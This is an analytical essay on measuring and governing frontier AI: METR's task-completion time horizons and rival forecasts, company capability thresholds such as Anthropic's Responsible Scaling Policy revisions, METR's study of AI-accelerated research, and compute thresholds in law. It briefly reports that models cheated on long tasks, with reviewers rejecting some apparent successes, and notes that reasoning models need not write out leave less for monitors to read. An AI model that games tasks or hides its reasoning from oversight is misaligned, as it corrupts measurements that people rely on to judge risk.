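A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, so a model's chance on any one of them may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

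### How one curve produces rival forecasts

A one-hour horizon must double about 5.3 times (log₂ 40) to reach 40 hours. That takes 37 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 21 months if each takes four. Two people can accept every point on the graph and still disagree by more than a year about when the horizon will reach 40 hours, because one fits the line to all the data and the other fits it to recent models. If they also require 80% success, and this makes the horizon five times shorter, reaching 40 hours takes another 2.3 doublings, which add 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster.

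Kwa and colleagues similarly calculated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Extrapolating the full trend gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while the trend since 2024 gave 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that these ranges left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people, used the graph extensively. Its forecasters also assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. In August 2025, a reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's line reached four hours at 80% success by the end of the year. METR had just measured GPT-5's horizon at that success rate as 25 minutes. By the end of the year, the best horizon METR had measured was only about five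 hours even at 50% success, so the line was almost certainly too steep for 2025.

The graph has also changed the minds of people who take catastrophic risk seriously. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. When models did not reach it, Greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was somewhat, but not dramatically, faster than before, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024.

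By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

By November, Mowshowitz thought that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). This estimate followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and added the assumption that no bottleneck would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz judged events to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, although that scenario's time-horizon predictions for 2025 had been too fast.

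People who hold the normal-technology view can accept the curve and expect adoption to lag behind it. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and produce results that a computer cannot score. When METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

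In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to attack forecasts that extend the curve. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's curve were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

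A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If real-world horizons grew as fast as the curve, the gap would only delay the predicted dates by that long. Naam's case therefore depends more on the claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly, and the evidence for that covers one company from June to October. Naam also had to convert scores from another index into time horizons, and discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

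The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, has used the method more narrowly, to estimate how well a model does mathematics when it cannot write out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the institute put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 30 minutes, and gives its own rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes from a broader set of tasks. Its writers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. These results matter for efforts to catch misbehaving models by reading their reasoning, because a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning out leaves less to read.

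### What the critics dispute

The most common complaint is that people apply a result about software to everything else. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* made this point about social media posts and acknowledged that METR's paper did not claim so much. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

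Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises METR's common unit but points out that AI can fail at simple spatial reasoning and quickly finish tasks that would take people a very long time. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the original model card proposal, has likewise questioned whether longer tasks are necessarily harder.

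METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones for "messiness", using 16 factors such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. But Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on both halves. The critics are right about the level of ability, but these results give them little reason to expect progress to stall.

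A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a contractor an hour may therefore take an employee who knows the project only three to 12 minutes. This could explain part of Naam's gap, if the companies based their task times on people who knew the code.

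Popular accounts often overlook these distinctions. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, presents the 50% horizon as the length of work AI can complete "reliably", although a model is expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not twice as good in any obvious sense. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, one of the paper's co-authors, has said people read too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways".

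Statistical checks support the trend more than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

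*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the same multiple represents different amounts of progress at different points on the graph. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The best models had already passed this easier range by early 2025, so it cannot explain the rapid doublings since then.

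### The measure runs out of long tasks

METR has revised the measure several times. In January 2026, it introduced a larger set of tasks, moved its tests to Inspect, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. In March, it corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

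| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 to 110 minutes, depending on the version of the analysis |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. Once few tasks are too hard for a model, a handful of successes or failures can greatly change its horizon. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the graph might soon be obsolete. In May, METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

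Cheating makes results on the longest tasks harder to interpret. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. It gives METR's doubling time for models since 2023 as about 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158. This is close to the four months that some press reports mistakenly attribute to the original graph.

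METR published a new version in November with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The longer tasks are hard enough to test the best models again, but most of the human completion times are estimates.

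The new version also includes a few tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI reported a related gap that week in *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of AI use inside the company. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

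*BRIDGE* (2026) offers a way to add tasks to the measure without timing more people. It estimates a task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into hours. The method assumes a stable relation between how hard a task is for AI and how long it takes people, which some critics doubt.

The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is another common reference point. Mowshowitz cites it as evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and OpenAI tracks its models on an internal version. Epoch can add new benchmarks as models master old ones, without having to time people doing tasks, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning. Naam converted its scores into human hours to compare them with company data, and critics questioned whether the index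 was suitable for that.

### Shared measurements, separate arguments

The graph helps people who measure AI work together. Contractors supply the human times, much as Grinnell's collectors supplied field notes, and they need no opinion about superintelligence. METR runs the tests on Inspect and publishes its code and data, so outsiders can recompute the results. ErnestScribbler has asked for more data to test the remaining bias.

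There is much less evidence of joint work between the camps. The *AI 2027* forecasters have written a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", but people can argue about the graph without contributing to one another's work. They mainly use it as shared evidence. The graph is still useful because it can prove a forecast wrong. Greenblatt and Cotra both used METR's measurements to revise their expectations, in opposite directions, within seven months.

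Critics and METR also agree that tests should include messier work, and the November tasks are a step in that direction. The critics may deserve little credit, since Kwa and colleagues had already called for more realistic tests in the original paper. But the two sides are starting to rely on different evidence. A forecaster can now cite a time horizon of a working week on METR's new tasks, while a sceptic can cite Naam's figure of 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The figures are based on different tasks and success rates, so neither refutes the other.

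## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Some AI companies have safety policies that attach consequences to measurements like METR's graph, which does not itself require anyone to act. The companies name a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In February 2026, it dropped the policy's best-known feature, an implied promise to stop training models that it could not make safe.

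### If X, then Y

An if-then commitment links a capability to a set of safeguards. The capability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards might be filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. If a model gains the capability before the safeguards are ready, the company delays the model's release or training until they are in place.

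People who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will ever arrive can accept the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists within a year gets a promise they expect to take effect soon. Someone who thinks this is a fantasy gives up very little, because the company only has to run tests until the capability appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, hoped that a conditional pause would therefore win much broader support than an immediate one. Such a commitment is a good example of what Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement, and is much more specific than a promise of "responsible AI development".

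The worried person and the sceptic still need to agree on how to tell that a model has reached X. They can put this off while models are weak, but not once a model comes close to X.

The present-harms camp has less reason to care about these policies. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a hiring program that rejects qualified women would not cross any of the policy's thresholds. The company deals with other harms in separate rules and research.

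### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people make dangerous weapons would need ASL-3, with stricter controls on misuse and on access to the model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would require.

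Looking back on this policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that competitors would copy the policy in a "race to the top", and that governments might eventually turn such policies into law. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected to need governments' help with the most capable models, since one company was unlikely to keep out state-backed attackers alone.

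Competitors copied it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, that would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

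The signatories included Meta, which let anyone download its main models, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, as well as the American companies that did not offer their models for download. The commitments mostly let each company choose its own thresholds, which probably made it easier for such different businesses to sign.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by 2025. Most included capability thresholds, protection for model weights, safeguards on use, and conditions for halting deployment or development. METR's list left out eight of the twenty signatories. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also count twelve companies with such frameworks and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

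### Three definitions of a dangerous biologist

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for help with biological weapons, but define it differently. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with few resources |
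| What they could do | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| How much help counts | "Significantly" helps | Meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | A substantial increase in ability |
| Higher threshold | Helping expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making one without human intervention | None |
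| What the company must do at the lower threshold | Maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Put adequate safeguards in place before release | Have a senior committee approve the argument that the model is safe before general release |

A tester could therefore give one model a single set of biology questions and reach different verdicts under the three policies. Because OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, a model's help counts even if a competitor's model already offers the same help. Meta took nearly the opposite approach in its February 2025 framework, reserving its highest level of risk for models that would "uniquely" enable an attack. Under that rule, each dangerous model that someone else releases makes Meta's next model less likely to reach that level.

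None of the three definitions in the table specifies a test score. Each company has to decide how much help is "significant" or "substantial". This made the thresholds easy to adopt, but it also meant that a company could not determine from a test alone whether a model had crossed one.

### Safeguards that companies added

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold, though it had not established this. The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways round the classifiers, and limited how quickly data could leave its servers so that a thief would need longer to copy the model's weights.

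Karnofsky believes the classifiers would have been much weaker without the policy. Engineers had to run them cheaply on every relevant product, other staff had to deal with customers blocked by mistake, and partners that sold access to Claude had to use the classifiers too. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, but the policy gave them a common target. This is good evidence that a threshold can coordinate people who disagree about a risk, although, as with Google's Data Cards, most of them worked for one company.

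Other companies took similar steps within about three months. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level for biology, though it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for its own threshold. The companies defined their thresholds differently, but their models were probably approaching the same level of ability, and each company could see what its competitors were doing.

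Anthropic loosened one of its security requirements shortly before it had to meet it. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows that version 2.2 of its safety policy, effective 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the change minor. Few companies could stop a determined and expert employee, so the narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the episode shows how easily a company that writes both a threshold and the requirements it triggers can change those requirements.

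### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic was more disappointed by its attempt to persuade others. In February 2026, it wrote that, apart from a limited effect, its hope of bringing people closer to agreement about the dangers "did not play out in practice". It had expected a model to cross a threshold visibly, but it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model had clearly come close to a threshold and nobody could say whether it had crossed it.

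Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about viruses without being much use to a novice in a laboratory, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

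When a result is ambiguous, a cautious company can add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did, but persuading a competitor or a government with that result is much harder. Someone who already fears AI may conclude that the model might help to start a pandemic, while a sceptic may conclude that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Both readings fit the evidence, and the two sides can't use the threshold to settle their disagreement.

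Grinnell's field rules were exact, whatever his collectors thought of their purpose, but Anthropic's policy became less exact. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had good reasons, since its most accurate tests changed frequently and a fixed test might miss a new danger. But the change left the company's critics with a common threshold and no common procedure for deciding when a model had reached it.

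Fixed procedures at least let Anthropic identify its own lapses. In 2024, it reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Readers can dispute the company's judgment that the risk from these lapses was minimal, but not that the evaluations were late.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced most of the policy on 24 February 2026. The old version required it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that this could make the world less safe, because if careful companies stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*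 quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also said that governments had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for changing their minds. It added that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards its higher levels required. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, which described its highest standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

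The new policy has two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, including protecting against most state hackers at certain thresholds. Anthropic promises to argue for the second list but does not commit to following it if other companies don't.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

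Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which could greatly accelerate research in a field such as AI or weapons development. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must delay until it matches them. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

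It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each Risk Report describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against them, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Unlike most system cards, a Risk Report assesses the company's overall level of risk, and it can cover powerful models that only Anthropic's staff use.

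Version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and important information has been removed from its public version. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, request such reviews at other times.

### How firm was the promise?

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it as a correction of mistakes in the original design. He argued that a rigid commitment can force a company to take burdensome measures that reduce risk very little. It also encourages self-deception, because if admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would mean stopping work for years, staff will look for reasons to conclude that it has not. He thought goals motivated people best when they were ambitious but achievable, which was true of the classifiers but not of security against the best state hackers.

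He did not rule out a unilateral pause, but he opposed promising one in advance. He expected that a pause, in the politics of early 2026, would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire staff. He also wished the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment.

Critics answered that Anthropic had benefited from that impression. In the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke promises and how much it gained from people who had relied on them. Others said employees had assured them that the policy bound the company, and that people had chosen jobs partly on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against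 Anthropic also cited the change.

The texts give each side some support. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the company could always revise the policy, and every version had an exception. In 2023, the exception applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly malicious developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it applied if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a similar exception.

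The exception does not fully answer the critics, because Anthropic removed the promise before the exception applied. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". People who read the old policy as a promise with one stated exception have good reason to feel misled, though they could have noticed that Anthropic was free to rewrite it.

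Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honour, or to invoke the exception and then have a reason to play down the danger. They welcomed the Risk Reports and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

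They still thought dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning and would have attracted much more attention than a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies going ahead. They also feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They argued that if Anthropic really believes no company can act alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

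Williams and Freund's verdict is persuasive on honesty but less so on accountability. Anthropic writes the goals, grades itself on them and decides what the public may read. Under the old promise, outsiders could simply ask whether Anthropic had stopped. The new documents contain far more information, but readers have to trust the company for most of it.

### Doubling the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research attracted most of the attention in 2026. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, it might improve itself so quickly that the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic added the threshold in 2024 and has since redefined it several times.

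| Date | Version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and dramatically accelerating the growth of AI's effective scale |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | The same, but stating that "progress" means AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
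| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause |

The entry-level researcher threshold was the lowest of these after 2024, and Anthropic removed it just as it became hard to show that models had not reached it. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold. If a model had reached the lower one, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The new policy only recommends that the industry make such a case, although Anthropic had already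 published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The timing looks bad, though Anthropic must have been preparing such a large rewrite for some time.

April's clarification also changed what Anthropic had to measure. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the rate of progress, because they also need computing power and time to run experiments. A company could therefore double its staff's productivity and remain well short of the threshold.

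In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how badly people estimate AI's effect on their own work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

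The July definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gave the company a number to compare with its measurements. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explained the new threshold and reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR later read a fuller, private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described that estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

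According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one important measure. METR thought Anthropic would have informed the public better by describing this as roughly two rather than less than two. Hardly anyone would have cared about a difference of 0.03 if there had been no threshold at two. Anthropic's wording accurately described its central estimate but gave readers a much clearer impression than the evidence justified.

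### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside reviewers had little access at first. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed a different part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

METR's study of AI research went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

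METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

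Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress had doubled, it would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help from AI. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

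METR agreed in a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic meant as an early warning. These conclusions are compatible because research can speed up dramatically before any model could cause a disaster.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz praised the company for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions in exchange, but suggested that Congress should demand the full report. The secrecy is unusually awkward here because details of how AI speeds up research would help the public judge the danger but would also help competitors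 increase it.

METR's figures also left it unclear whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, since 2 lies well inside the confidence interval. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, though she was writing in a personal capacity and without access to the unredacted study.

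On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The July definition covered both observed and expected progress, so Anthropic and Cotra could agree that the company had met the threshold while disagreeing about how fast its research was already progressing. Investors now also had to consider what the threshold meant for the value of the shares.

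### The delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and it wanted to better protect the new model's weights. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

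Amodei did not attribute the delay to any threshold in that passage either. A connection is plausible because Anthropic declared in the month the delay began that it had met the AI research threshold. The work also overlaps with what Anthropic's policy recommends to the industry at that threshold, including much stronger security and evidence that models do not have dangerous goals.

But under version 3.0, meeting the threshold would have required a delay only if Anthropic also had clear evidence of a lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that they had all contained the risk. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so a secure lead seems unlikely. The delay was therefore probably the kind of voluntary decision that Anthropic had explicitly reserved the right to make in version 3.1.

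The delay gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without promising to. It was also a small step, which members of the AI Futures Project estimated would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for laws that would slow it down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

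In November, outsiders learned about the higher standard and the delay only after Anthropic had decided on both. Under an if-then commitment, they would have known beforehand which capability would make Anthropic stop the training and what it had to do before resuming.

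## Training-compute thresholds

A company that promises safeguards for dangerous models has to test each model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the results are often ambiguous. Lawmakers wanted a simpler way to decide which companies their rules should cover, preferably one that works before a model exists. In Washington, Brussels and several American states, they chose to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶.

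### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting fragments of text, or tokens, and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. For each token, a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic again, so *Scale or Reason?* (2025) counts a training step as three times the work of a prediction. Two times three gives the usual estimate:

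*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three government institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is almost four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. EU law therefore presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", while California law does not count it as a frontier model.

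Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips and how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would take a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips never sustain full speed in training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can make this estimate without seeing the model.

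Developers plan large training runs carefully and can calculate the compute they will use in advance, but they can test a model's abilities only after training it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because compute is expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

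### From an executive order to state law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that no model then in use had reached the 10²⁶ threshold.

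President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but by then legislators had begun to copy its compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the high thresholds in American bills as inspired by the order. Rijo (2026) records in *Explaining frontier model* that California and New York now both use 10²⁶.

| Instrument | Compute line | Cost or revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
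| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological data) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | None, but the European Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
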